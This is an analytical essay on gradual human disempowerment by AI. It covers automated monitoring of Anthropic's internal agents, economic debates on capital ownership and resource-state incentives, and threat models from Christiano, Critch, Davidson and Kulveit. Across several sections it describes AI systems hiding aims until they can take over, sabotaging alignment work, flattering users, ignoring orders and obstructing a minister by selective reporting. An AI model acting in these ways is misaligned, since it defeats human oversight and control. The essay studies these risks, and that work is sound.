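Some of Anthropic's other figures tell us more about supervision. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before it happened. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked over 20,000, or about one in 47,000. Another system examined the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, with about 50 of the most serious cases going to people.

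No group of people could read everything that 30,000 agents do, so it is reasonable to let software do most of the checking. But the software also chooses which 50 cases people see, which is a mild form of agenda control. If it failed to recognise a new kind of misbehaviour, the 50 cases probably wouldn't include any examples. A small random sample, like the insurer's 200 claims, would be a useful check on this.

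In an outside assessment, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR concluded that human researchers still controlled development and mostly used AI as an assistant, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff using the best internal model thought it made them around 12 times as productive, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge their own productivity.

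Outsiders can check only some of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, though METR could still share its main conclusions. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that public information about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says that existing data may not show whether people's ability to oversee the research is keeping up with it.

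If METR is right about the acceleration, Anthropic would find it very expensive to go back to working without AI, and a company that did so alone would fall behind its competitors. This is strong evidence of the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But people can still reverse a decision when doing so is expensive, as long as they have the authority and the skills.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. The insurer could switch off its software for a week each year and see how many claims its adjusters settled correctly. Anthropic could give some of its researchers a month without Claude. They would get less done, so it would be more useful to compare their output with what similar teams managed a few years ago. If they did about as well, the company would have delegated a lot of work but could still take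 it back. If they did much worse, it would help to repeat the test after a few months of practice, because rusty skills can recover. It would be more worrying if they didn't recover, or if no manager was willing to allow the test.

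## Whether owning capital would keep people in charge

The insurer's adjusters may no longer be able to overrule its software, but its shareholders still own the company. They can collect the profits, replace the board and sell their shares. Even if AI did nearly all the work everywhere, people might still run the economy as its owners.

### Living as shareholders

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson argues that owning capital could keep people in charge. He accepts that human wages would disappear, but he argues that people own the world's assets now and would keep them by default. Those assets would produce a very large income, which AI could invest on their owners' behalf.

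If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Davidson thinks even paid AI systems might never save much. Anyone with more compute can run more AI workers, so competition could push their wages down to the cost of the compute they run on. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the income and give the revenue to people.

He also sees no reason why competition would turn AI systems into owners. The café owner in the first section has to let software run her business to keep up with the café across the road, but she doesn't have to transfer ownership to the software.

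Suppose the bookkeeper who lives on dividends has $500,000 in shares. Today she would probably hold them through a fund and never vote at a shareholders' meeting. An AI adviser that worked only for her could read every company's accounts, vote as she would want and warn her when managers were wasting money. Owners might then have more influence over companies than they do now.

### The landowners who missed the factories

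The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that owning capital has failed to keep people in power before. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the land, then the main form of capital. Industry needed huge investments in canals, railways and factories, so aristocrats seemed well placed to own the new economy too. Within 100 to 200 years they were a minor force at best, and in many countries this happened peacefully.

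Most of the growth came from new kinds of capital, and many of the people who owned it had started small. An industrialist could borrow enough for one mill, build a second from the profits and never need an aristocrat's money. A landowner who wanted a stake in every promising mill would have struggled to find them in time. Millidge thinks modern investors have the same difficulty, because index funds buy established companies and nobody can buy a stake in every startup.

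Davidson replied that people wouldn't have to rely on index funds, because AI could look for new companies on their behalf, as venture capitalists do for their clients. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, answered that skill isn't the only obstacle. Most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their adviser was. Small investors can buy shares once such companies go public, but by then much of the growth has gone to private investors.

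This is a good objection to the idea that everyone could live as a shareholder, but it doesn't explain why AI systems would end up with the assets, since the same laws exclude most AI systems too. Duvenaud suggested that a few AI systems inside successful companies could copy themselves quickly and build on their advantage. But people with the same access and equally good AI could presumably expand just as fast. Davidson concluded that these restrictions would mostly concentrate wealth among the people who can legally invest.

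### Small leaks

AI systems own nothing today, so they would have to get their first assets from people. Millidge expects them to do this by understanding new businesses better than the owners of capital do.

A landowner who knows that a field produces £100 a year more than the farmer needs to live on can charge nearly £100 in rent. Then an industrialist wants the field for a mill that will earn £1,000. The landowner doesn't know this, and his neighbours also have fields to let, so he charges £150 and the industrialist keeps £850. AI agents that started businesses nobody else understood could keep value in the same way and reinvest it.

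Millidge argues that even tiny losses add up. If people lose 1% of their share of the economy in every round of investment, they have half of it left after 69 rounds. He thinks established owners in real economies probably capture less than half of new value. If their share halved every round, less than 1% of it would remain after seven rounds.

He calls it "essentially mathematically impossible" to keep ownership of a growing economy without capturing all the new value, but this assumes that nothing flows back to people. If AI systems also lost 1% of their share to people each round, through taxes or bad investments, people's share would settle at 50%. If AI systems lost 3%, it would settle at 75%.

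An AI system can also keep the £850 only if it can own property. Under present law the money would go to a company's owners, even if they didn't understand how the company had earned it. Millidge's argument is about AI agents that act independently of people, which he sees little direct economic reason to build. He would prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs, so he and Davidson are closer than they first appear.

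Such agents could still arise through mistakes, malicious people or companies slowly giving their software more autonomy. Some people also want to give AI systems property rights deliberately. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AI systems with these rights would soon own everything. A co-author replied that the answer depended partly on whether people kept an advantage in producing some goods. That is only slightly reassuring, because people in Restrepo's model keep a comparative advantage while their share of income falls towards zero.

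### How different growth rates change people's share

Suppose people own 95% of all assets and AI-controlled funds own the other 5%. After consumption, people's wealth grows by 15% a year and the funds grow by 30%. The table starts with total assets of 100.

| Year | People's assets | AI-controlled assets | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 384 | 69 | 85% |
| 20 | 1,555 | 950 | 62% |
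| 30 | 6,290 | 13,100 | 32% |
| 40 | 25,447 | 180,594 | 12% |

People lose their majority of total assets after 24 years, but after 40 years they are about 270 times as rich as at the start, so their disempowerment seems to be only relative. It could become absolute if, for example, the price of land rose in line with total assets. Land would then cost about 2,060 times as much after 40 years, and people could afford only 13% as much of it as at the start.

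The effect disappears if the growth rates are equal. People would keep their 95% whether everything grew by 15% or 30%. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that everyone would earn the same return because they would have roughly equally good AI investment advisers. A small difference in growth rates would take a long time to matter. With rates of 15% and 16%, people would keep their majority for 340 years.

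Consumption is an obvious reason for a large difference in growth rates. If both groups earned 30% a year on their wealth and people spent half of what they earned, people's wealth would grow by 15% a year, as in the table. But by year 40 they would be spending about 270 times as much as at the start. If they spent the same amount every year instead, their share would level off at about 90%. People would therefore lose control of the economy through spending alone only if their spending kept growing enormously.

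Attitudes to risk could also affect whether people keep their share of wealth. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discuss this using the Kelly rule, a formula for making wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. Suppose an investor can bet repeatedly at even odds with a 60% chance of winning. If she never bets, her wealth doesn't grow, and if she always bets everything, she will eventually lose it all. Under the Kelly rule, she bets 20% of her wealth each time, and it grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. If everyone has the same saving rate and the same opportunities, those who roughly follow the rule are likely to own nearly everything eventually. People saving for a safe retirement might choose to bet less than the rule recommends, while an AI-controlled fund with no retirement to plan for might not. But people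 could tell their advisers to follow the rule with money they didn't need.

The advisers might also keep some of the return. Davidson tried to make the strongest case against his own view, and imagined a world in which people can compete only by using AI systems that divert more than 99% of the value to other aims. He doubts things would get this bad. If they did, people would lose their share because of misalignment, which means that AI pursues aims its developers or users didn't intend. Owning more capital at the start would only delay that loss.

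### Who protects the property

The bookkeeper's shares are worth something only while somebody enforces her claim to them. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit (2026) points out that a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or a company. The right holds because the state can notice violations and is willing to act on them. He had earlier told Davidson that people in Britain and the United States think of property as very stable, but they would depend more on the state if they lived on capital.

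Davidson objected that people's savings already depend entirely on the state. Duvenaud replied that workers can still earn a living if they lose their savings, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

He is right about the damage, but that doesn't make confiscation more likely. A stronger reason to expect more of it is that the implicit alignment that protects workers doesn't extend to people who only own things. Governments need workers to cooperate, and can't get good bookkeeping out of people they have robbed and jailed. They don't need the same cooperation from owners, because a data centre runs just as well after the government has seized everyone's shares in it.

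Human property might also be safer if AI systems owned property themselves. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that such systems would respect human property even if people contributed nothing and lived entirely on their investments, because taking it might damage capital markets. This is plausible if people and AI systems own shares in the same companies. But owners don't always see an attack on another group's property as a threat to their own. Colonial governments, for example, took land from the people living on it while protecting settlers' titles. AI systems could make the same distinction if human property were easy to identify.

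### Income without a say

Even if the bookkeeper keeps all her shares, they may give her little control. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, distinguish between receiving income from capital and controlling it. A non-voting share, for example, provides income without control.

Voting shares don't provide much control either. Millidge says investors usually own small parts of many companies and know little about any of them, while managers know their own company well and can focus on it. Shareholders can prevent the worst abuses but rarely decide much else. He expects managers' advantage to grow if they are AI systems that work faster and understand more than the owners. People could then irreversibly lose control while still owning nearly everything on paper.

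Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors collected customs in the 13th century, when the king had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. It still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in them. A commenter objected that this loss of power was hardly gradual, since Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and its allies overthrew James II. The objection is fair, and it makes the example a poor guide to how people might lose control peacefully, though the example does show that a ruler's title can last for centuries after the power has gone.

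Davidson answers that owners would have truthful AI advisers to explain what the managers were doing. He doesn't think handing over decisions is bad in itself, because an AI system that does what its owner wants could increase her control over the result.

Kulveit replies that AI could also change what owners want. He compares people dealing with much more capable AI systems to a five-year-old, whose parents can often change her wishes just by explaining the consequences. If she had a trust fund, she would have very little influence over how the adults invested it, and not much over what she came to want from it. Davidson argues that people would own the AI systems that produced books, news and entertainment, so they would still control how those systems influenced them. Duvenaud doubts that ownership would help much, since people already publish clickbait because it pays. Shareholders in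 a company that profited from manipulating people might let it continue, even if they were being manipulated too.

Owners might do better if they acted together. Someone who owned both competing cafés could slow both down without either losing customers to the other. If people held 95% of all companies through a few large funds, those funds could restrain every company at once. They would be somewhat like the monopolist in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, which has a reason to limit its own layoffs. But companies that take instructions from the same owners hardly compete, so people would keep control partly by giving up dynamism.

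### What resource-rich states suggest

Everyone, including shareholders, would also depend on a government whose incentives had changed. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments build schools and roads partly because educated, productive citizens pay more tax. A government funded by the profits of AI companies would get no such return, so it would have less reason to spend money on people.

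They compare this with rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their citizens. Many of these countries treat ordinary people badly. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But Congo has also had terrible wars, which makes it hard to blame the minerals alone.

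Oman and Equatorial Guinea are easier to compare. Their resource income per person was similar between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. A ruler with plenty of oil money can therefore choose whether to look after people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, found that Gulf monarchies built welfare states when their rulers faced a credible threat of revolt.

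Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would survive advanced AI, because governments could identify rebels early and use autonomous drones against them. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They suggest that people can have power because production needs them or because they can cause enough destruction, and that the second kind of power could remain widespread. In a comment on their essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that weapons such as engineered viruses mostly endanger other people, not a state that runs on machines. A government that feared such weapons would also have a reason to control its population more tightly. This seems right, so the ability to cause destruction is a very poor substitute for being needed in production.

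Norway is the best-known counterexample to the curse. It has invested its oil income in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and its people live very well. It was already a stable democracy with an honest and capable civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. A democracy that became rich from AI might therefore remain democratic.

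The Norwegian example has two weaknesses. A commenter on LessWrong's edition of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions explain their different outcomes. The Norwegian government also gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil. Norwegians still do the country's work and pay taxes on their wages, so Norway's experience doesn't show what happens when a government can manage without its citizens' labour.

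Even the most oil-dependent states need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, and know the oil may run out. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove both restraints. Trammell and Ho reply that nothing rules out supporting everyone indefinitely, as developed countries already support pensioners and disabled people, but workers pay for most of that support.

The economist Jeffrey Frankel disputes the economic version of the resource curse in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse* (2026). He argues that oil and gas production needn't crowd out manufacturing, and that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway doesn't support the claim that it does. Even if he is right, a country could have plenty of factories and still have a government with little reason to serve its people, especially if the factories employed nobody.

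### AI systems in charge, or a few people

Davidson's argument applies to people as a group, but most people own very little capital. He expects economic power to become much more concentrated among humans, which is different from AI systems holding it.

Trammell and Patel explain why wealth could become so concentrated. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets little use out of a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, each addition earned less, while workers became scarcer relative to capital and their wages rose. If robots can do the work, new machines no longer need people to operate them, so capital can keep accumulating without becoming much less useful, and nearly all income goes to whoever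 owns it.

In the United States, ownership of public companies was already very unequal in 2023:

| Households by wealth | Share of public stocks |
|---|---|
| Wealthiest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Bottom 50% | 1% |

Many poorer households have most of their wealth in a home, which would do little to help them profit from automation. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient for US income before redistribution is 0.42. Trammell and Patel suggest that it could reach about 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest figure recorded for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014.

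Inequality would keep growing if the rich also saved more or had better investments. Their investments may well be better, because the share of US corporate capital in private companies has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel think one reason is that much of a modern company's value is in technology that outsiders find hard to assess. Only large investors can afford to investigate it properly. AI might reduce this advantage by making such companies easier to value.

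Founders of new companies have often displaced old fortunes. Trammell and Patel point out that this stops when the entrepreneurs are AI systems that somebody owns, because a successful new firm then makes an existing owner richer. Firms could compete constantly, making the economy dynamic in the thin sense, while the same families remained the wealthiest for generations.

Kulveit thinks AI systems will own the capital instead of these families. In the discussion below his 2026 essay, he put the chance that Trammell's central assumptions hold at around one in 100, though this is a guess. The earlier growth example can't settle the disagreement, because the numbers in the table would be the same if a few hundred families' wealth grew by 30% a year and everyone else's grew by 15%. The outcome depends more on whether the law lets AI systems own property and whether the AI systems that manage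 people's money are loyal to those people.

Most people might have as little say under a few human owners as under AI, but AI control would be more dangerous. Human owners need air, food and a habitable planet, and some of them would probably be generous. Davidson adds that if only a few dozen people controlled the leading companies and governments, they could cooperate fairly easily to avoid losing control to AI. Kulveit doubts that they would have this much freedom, because people nominally in charge of a large institution often end up serving it.

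Another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* imagines an owner of capital accepting a deal in which he is rich and powerful for 100 years and an AI system then gets full control of his assets. If enough of his rivals accepted such deals, he might have to do the same to keep up. Davidson replies that an owner wouldn't need the deal if he could leave his assets to an AI system that represented his interests. The co-author worries that such a system might perform much worse than the alternatives. Owners who insisted on using one would then fall behind.

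## Whether gradual loss of control is a separate risk from sudden catastrophe

An owner who contracted to hand his assets to an AI system in 100 years' time would lose them on an agreed date. Most warnings about AI describe a much faster catastrophe, in which a misaligned system hides its aims until it is strong enough to take over before anyone can respond, or somebody uses AI to make a weapon that kills millions. Most research on catastrophic AI risk has concentrated on dangers like these. If gradual disempowerment is only a slower version of them, the same research might prevent it too.

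Two risks can differ in their causes, speeds and remedies but lead to the same end state. For example, a fire started by a spark can destroy a house in an hour, while rot caused by damp can destroy it over 20 years. They need different remedies, because a smoke alarm can't detect rot.

We can compare sudden and gradual loss of control to AI by cause, course, end state and remedy. The comparison is not straightforward, partly because one of the first people to describe gradual loss of control thought it could turn into the sudden kind.

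### A whimper and a bang

The first half of AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes "going out with a whimper" as AI pursues goals that are easy to measure. For example, a police force can count reported crimes much more easily than actual crimes. AI trained by trial and error to reduce reported crime might do so by discouraging complaints and hiding police mistakes. AI might also increase investors' wealth on paper while their real control over resources shrank.

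People could correct such problems for a while by choosing better measures. Christiano expects society to eventually become too complicated for this, so people would have to rely on more AI trained on easily measured goals. They might never agree that anything had gone wrong, because many would be getting richer and experts could reasonably disagree about whether the aims AI was pursuing were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

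In the second half, "going out with a bang", some AI systems try to gain influence. Developers might create such systems by accident, because performing well in training helps a system gain influence later. These systems could be useful and well behaved for years. But during a war or a major cyberattack, society might not recover if many automated systems failed at once. Influence-seeking systems would then have more to gain from the aftermath than from cooperating, and a few failures could spread quickly.

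Christiano thinks gradual loss of control makes a sudden catastrophe more dangerous, because many AI systems failing at once would do more harm if people had handed over more of the work. He also thinks people could lose control without any visible disaster. For example, generals might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it, and their attempts to respond might fail for the same reason. In his account, the two risks unfold differently, but both come from a failure to build AI that tries to do what people want.

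### When no single system is to blame

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, paid less attention to individual systems. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines software that first helps managers and then replaces them. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction and manufacturing trade more and more with one another until they need nothing from anyone else. They give their human workers generous retirements and sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to argue in court that they do harm. Their board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone is sure, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need, and humanity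 dies out.

Critch tells the story twice more, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks that automate to keep up, and the ending is the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and he catches up, and it doesn't much matter who is at the front. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than just one member. Similarly, fixing or shutting down one company's AI might achieve little if competition pushed another company into its place. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as build AI systems that care about people's survival.

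One reader of the essay asked what an aligned company would do differently. It would also automate everything and trade with other automated companies, but when would it use its resources against its shareholders' interests? The question is hard for Critch because the companies in his story have opaque objectives that came out of training, so they may simply be misaligned. Pollution would be a better example for him. A hundred companies could each serve their shareholders and still ruin the water supply together, because most of the harm from each company's pollution falls on other people. But governments can regulate pollution, so the story also depends on governments failing to do so.

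The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, which are abrupt disasters, from accumulative ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her accumulative scenario, in which manipulation, surveillance, weak digital security, economic disruption and violations of rights each do limited damage. Together they weaken society's ability to cope, until they set off a chain of events that ends in irreversible collapse. Her scenario is therefore mostly gradual but sudden at the end.

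### The same endings by different routes

Gradual and sudden loss of control could each end in mass death or in disempowerment, so end states don't separate the two risks any better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes three permanent end states: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may be numerous and prosperous but can never regain meaningful influence. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story in which gradual change kills nearly everyone. Robots gain legal rights, earn wages and run for office, and people become a small minority of customers and voters. Farmland then becomes more profitable under solar panels, and most of the remaining people starve. An AI system that seized power in a week, on the other hand,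 might keep everyone alive and comfortable.

Anyone adding up the dangers still has to count disempowerment without a catastrophe separately. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total probability in a way that can be written as:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, E is any of the three permanent outcomes, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three if the catastrophe happens. As a made-up example, suppose the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and humanity would then have an 80% chance of avoiding a permanent outcome. The first term is 10% × 20%, or 2%. If there is also a 1% chance of permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe, the total is 3%, and someone who studied only catastrophes would miss a third of the risk.

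The equation doesn't imply that the second term is large. It also separates outcomes rather than causes, so the same misaligned AI could contribute to both terms.

### Davidson's dilemma

Tom Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is mostly a useful way of looking at risks researchers already knew about. He argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the convincing scenarios either depend on misaligned AI or leave some people in power.

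If the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies have AI systems that are truthful and do what the leaders want, those systems will warn them when they are about to lose control. These few dozen people could then agree to slow down. If the systems give no warning because they are pursuing something else, misalignment is the cause of the loss of control. If the leaders keep their power while everyone else loses theirs, the result is a concentration of power among a few humans.

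Davidson's rough guess is that everyone losing power even though alignment is technically solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Even so, if misaligned AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, everyone losing power in this way would have a 1% chance, which seems worth some effort to prevent. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that a risk only has to be plausible enough to be worth considering, and Davidson then qualified his claim.

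Davidson also describes a case that fits his dilemma less neatly, in which AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't try to gain power. In his most detailed version, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers who like being flattered. Models that warn people about their loss of influence make the companies look bad, so companies stop offering them. People increasingly adopt ideologies that justify handing over more influence. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though he still thinks such large cultural changes are unlikely.

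He also doubts that this middle level of misalignment would last. People could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. If the systems were good enough to help, AI would become better aligned, and the improved AI could help further. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the problem would be power-seeking AI again. But honest systems might still make little progress, because nobody has a reliable way to check whether an AI system represents a person's long-term interests.

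### Aligned with whom?

Jan Kulveit replied that the dilemma depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI does what humanity would want after careful reflection, he agrees that the convincing versions depend on misalignment or concentrate power among people. But people often mean only that AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicting wishes reasonably well. An AI system could meet that standard while serving an institution rather than any person in it.

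He uses the US government as an example. If its AI systems serve the state in general, officials may end up approving whatever the systems recommend. If they serve the president personally, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which he expects both the state and its citizens to resist. People would therefore find the first design more acceptable, even though it might leave nobody in charge.

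Suppose a new minister wants to close a department. The department's AI, which is instructed to carry out the department's mission, sends her accurate reports on everything that closure would damage and a long list of legal difficulties. It never lies to her or disobeys. After two years she leaves office with the department still open, and the same AI briefs her successor. Human officials can obstruct ministers this way too, but they also retire, quarrel and change their minds.

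Davidson asked why the people in office wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI system aligned with the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. The second question is harder for Kulveit to answer, because an AI that faithfully followed a good constitution would protect people even when the economy didn't need them. But a department may reward behaviour that its official mission doesn't mention, and AI trained on the department's past decisions could also learn that behaviour.

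The disagreement is partly about how to define misalignment, because a broad enough definition would make Davidson right automatically. But the definition also affects what people test. A developer could correctly conclude that its model follows instructions while nobody checks whether the minister can still close the department.

### Why leaders might fail to agree

Krueger doubts that a few dozen leaders could easily coordinate. Cooperation usually produces a gain, and there may be no clearly correct way to divide it. Suppose two countries would both benefit from slowing their AI development. The leading country wants a deal that preserves its lead, and the other wants time to catch up. Even if each would accept either deal over none, they can end up with none because each holds out for the deal it prefers.

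Davidson raises another difficulty while trying to make the strongest case against his own view. Before one country can rely on another's AI to keep a promise, its own AI has to inspect the other system's training data and code. The second country refuses because the inspecting AI might send its secrets back to the first country, and it can't trust that AI because nobody has inspected it.

Krueger also expects safer AI to perform worse. If so, researchers might know how to build aligned AI while competition stopped companies from using it. Davidson accepts that competition could push people to hand control to misaligned AI, but would still call this a misalignment risk. That is fair, but it makes the remedy harder to see. More alignment research would help here only if it made safe AI cheaper or better, whereas a rule that applied to every company could help immediately.

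The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calling gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if developers learn to align AI with its users. He thinks people are unlikely to survive it for long. Failed coordination makes such an outcome possible, but is much weaker evidence that the outcome would happen by default, because rival governments and companies sometimes reach agreements.

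### How kings lost their power

The commenter who objected to Kulveit's comparison with the British monarchy argued that even the monarchy's later, peaceful losses of power came from fear of force. After the American Revolution and the execution of Louis XVI, British kings had good reason to give up their remaining powers peacefully. The equivalent for AI would be violent takeovers in some countries followed by peaceful surrender in others, which is closer to the traditional picture of sudden catastrophe.

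The commenter also thought that ideas had played a part. Most people were commoners, so most of the best writers were too, and the French court read Voltaire even though it disliked his opinions. If AI produced the most engaging books and films, and these argued for giving AI more power, people might be persuaded in a similar way. But the aristocracy had very few defenders as witty as Voltaire, whereas the commenter thought that pro-human groups with advanced AI might need only 1% of the AI systems producing content to make material as engaging as everyone else's. This is a good point, though audiences would still have to find that material among the content produced by the other 99%.

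Someone else in the discussion questioned whether medieval kings had much power to lose. They depended on wealthy lords, who valued the crown as a way to settle disputes without bloodshed. When later kings gained real power over the lords, this reason for having a king disappeared.

English history fits neither side well. Violence mattered a great deal, but Charles I's son was on the throne 11 years after his father was executed in 1649. The crown's powers shrank over centuries, with several sudden drops. If AI gained control in the same way, it would be hard to say whether humans had lost it gradually or suddenly.

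### Whether people would let it happen

People would probably resist losing control, as kings did. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that could slow the process. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. People have already gone on hunger strike against AI development and tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI.

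Jedlička expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI companies and people who have lost jobs or freedom because of them. He also thinks the outcome would differ between countries. For example, the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party can control how companies use AI. He therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is less likely.

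People may react before the technology arrives, and fear of disempowerment could lead them to prevent it. Expectations have the opposite effect in a bank run, where customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and can make it fail. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which expectations of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect AI's development.

This is a strong objection to any story in which nobody fights back. But the machine-breakers didn't stop mechanisation, and a screenwriters' strike works only while studios need screenwriters. People have the most power to resist early on, when many of the harms are still only predictions, and may have much less once the harms are obvious. A failed revolt could also make matters worse if it persuaded governments to automate the police.

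Jedlička accepts that suppressing a revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that people could still lose control permanently. The gradual scenario might also proceed as predicted for years before a revolution interrupted it. His criticism is therefore more convincing about how disempowerment would unfold than about how it would end.

### Losing control and never regaining it

A loss of control need not be a catastrophe. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without AI gaining any. If faulty software sent a town's food deliveries to the wrong places, the town could no longer reliably feed itself, even though no machine would be in charge of it.

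Control also exists at several levels. A shopkeeper who lets software order her stock has lost some control over her shelves, but she may still decide what kind of shop to run and whether to close it. Chin and colleagues point out that people have long been losing control in this broad sense. They cite a proposal by Stix and colleagues to classify such losses by severity and persistence.

Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it permanently. Citizens may have almost no influence just after a coup, but they have a good chance of regaining it if the army needs conscripts and everyone remembers how elections work. In another country, people may still vote on everything while AI runs the police, the power grid and the food supply, and no human knows how to run them. Those citizens have more influence today, but they may be more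 likely to lose it permanently.

Whether a loss of control is likely to be permanent depends on whether the chance of recovery falls over time. If people who have lost control have a 20% chance of regaining it in each decade, there is only an 11% chance that they are still without it after 100 years. If that chance starts at 20% but halves every decade, the probability that they never regain control is about 65%.

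In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave reasons why the chance to go back might shrink. He compared a heavily automated economy to one where people had delegated their work to 100 billion employees. There would be no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to remove them. Almost everyone doing anything in the world, including AI systems, would also oppose going back. People might have lost the necessary skills too, as in the RAND model.

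Permanence is the main reason Kulveit and colleagues consider gradual disempowerment an existential risk. If people could always take control back, disempowerment would be a serious political problem that later generations could solve. But permanence is the hardest part to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that it needs its own evidence, because even a very long period without recovery doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

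Davidson thinks the slow pace is a reason to leave much of the work for later. A sudden takeover might give nobody a second chance, whereas people could watch gradual disempowerment happen, understand it better than anyone does now, and use powerful AI to respond. Waiting is sensible if the signs are clear and the chance of recovery stays high. But in the example where that chance halves every decade, people who start trying immediately have a 35% chance of eventually recovering, while those who wait 20 years have only about 10%. Waiting is also more dangerous because, as Christiano warns, people may never agree that things have gone wrong.

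The remedies for the two risks partly overlap. Making AI truthful would help with both, because leaders can't respond to a danger that their advisers hide. But testing a new model for deception wouldn't show whether the insurer's four adjusters could still settle a claim themselves.

Gradual disempowerment could also make a sudden catastrophe worse. A commenter on Davidson's essay pointed out that fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if the economy still needed people. Another added that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. Some have come close, so being needed is at best partial protection. But people who had gradually lost that protection would be in more danger from any later misaligned AI or dictator. This is a reason to work on gradual disempowerment even if Davidson is right about its causes.

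### Whether disempowerment would be bad

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, has argued that gradual, peaceful human disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. Few people now regret that aristocrats lost much of their relative power in the Industrial Revolution. Many aristocrats still lived well because the economy was growing, and other people gained a great deal. Humanity might similarly grow richer while AI systems gained power. If those systems have interests, their gains would count too.

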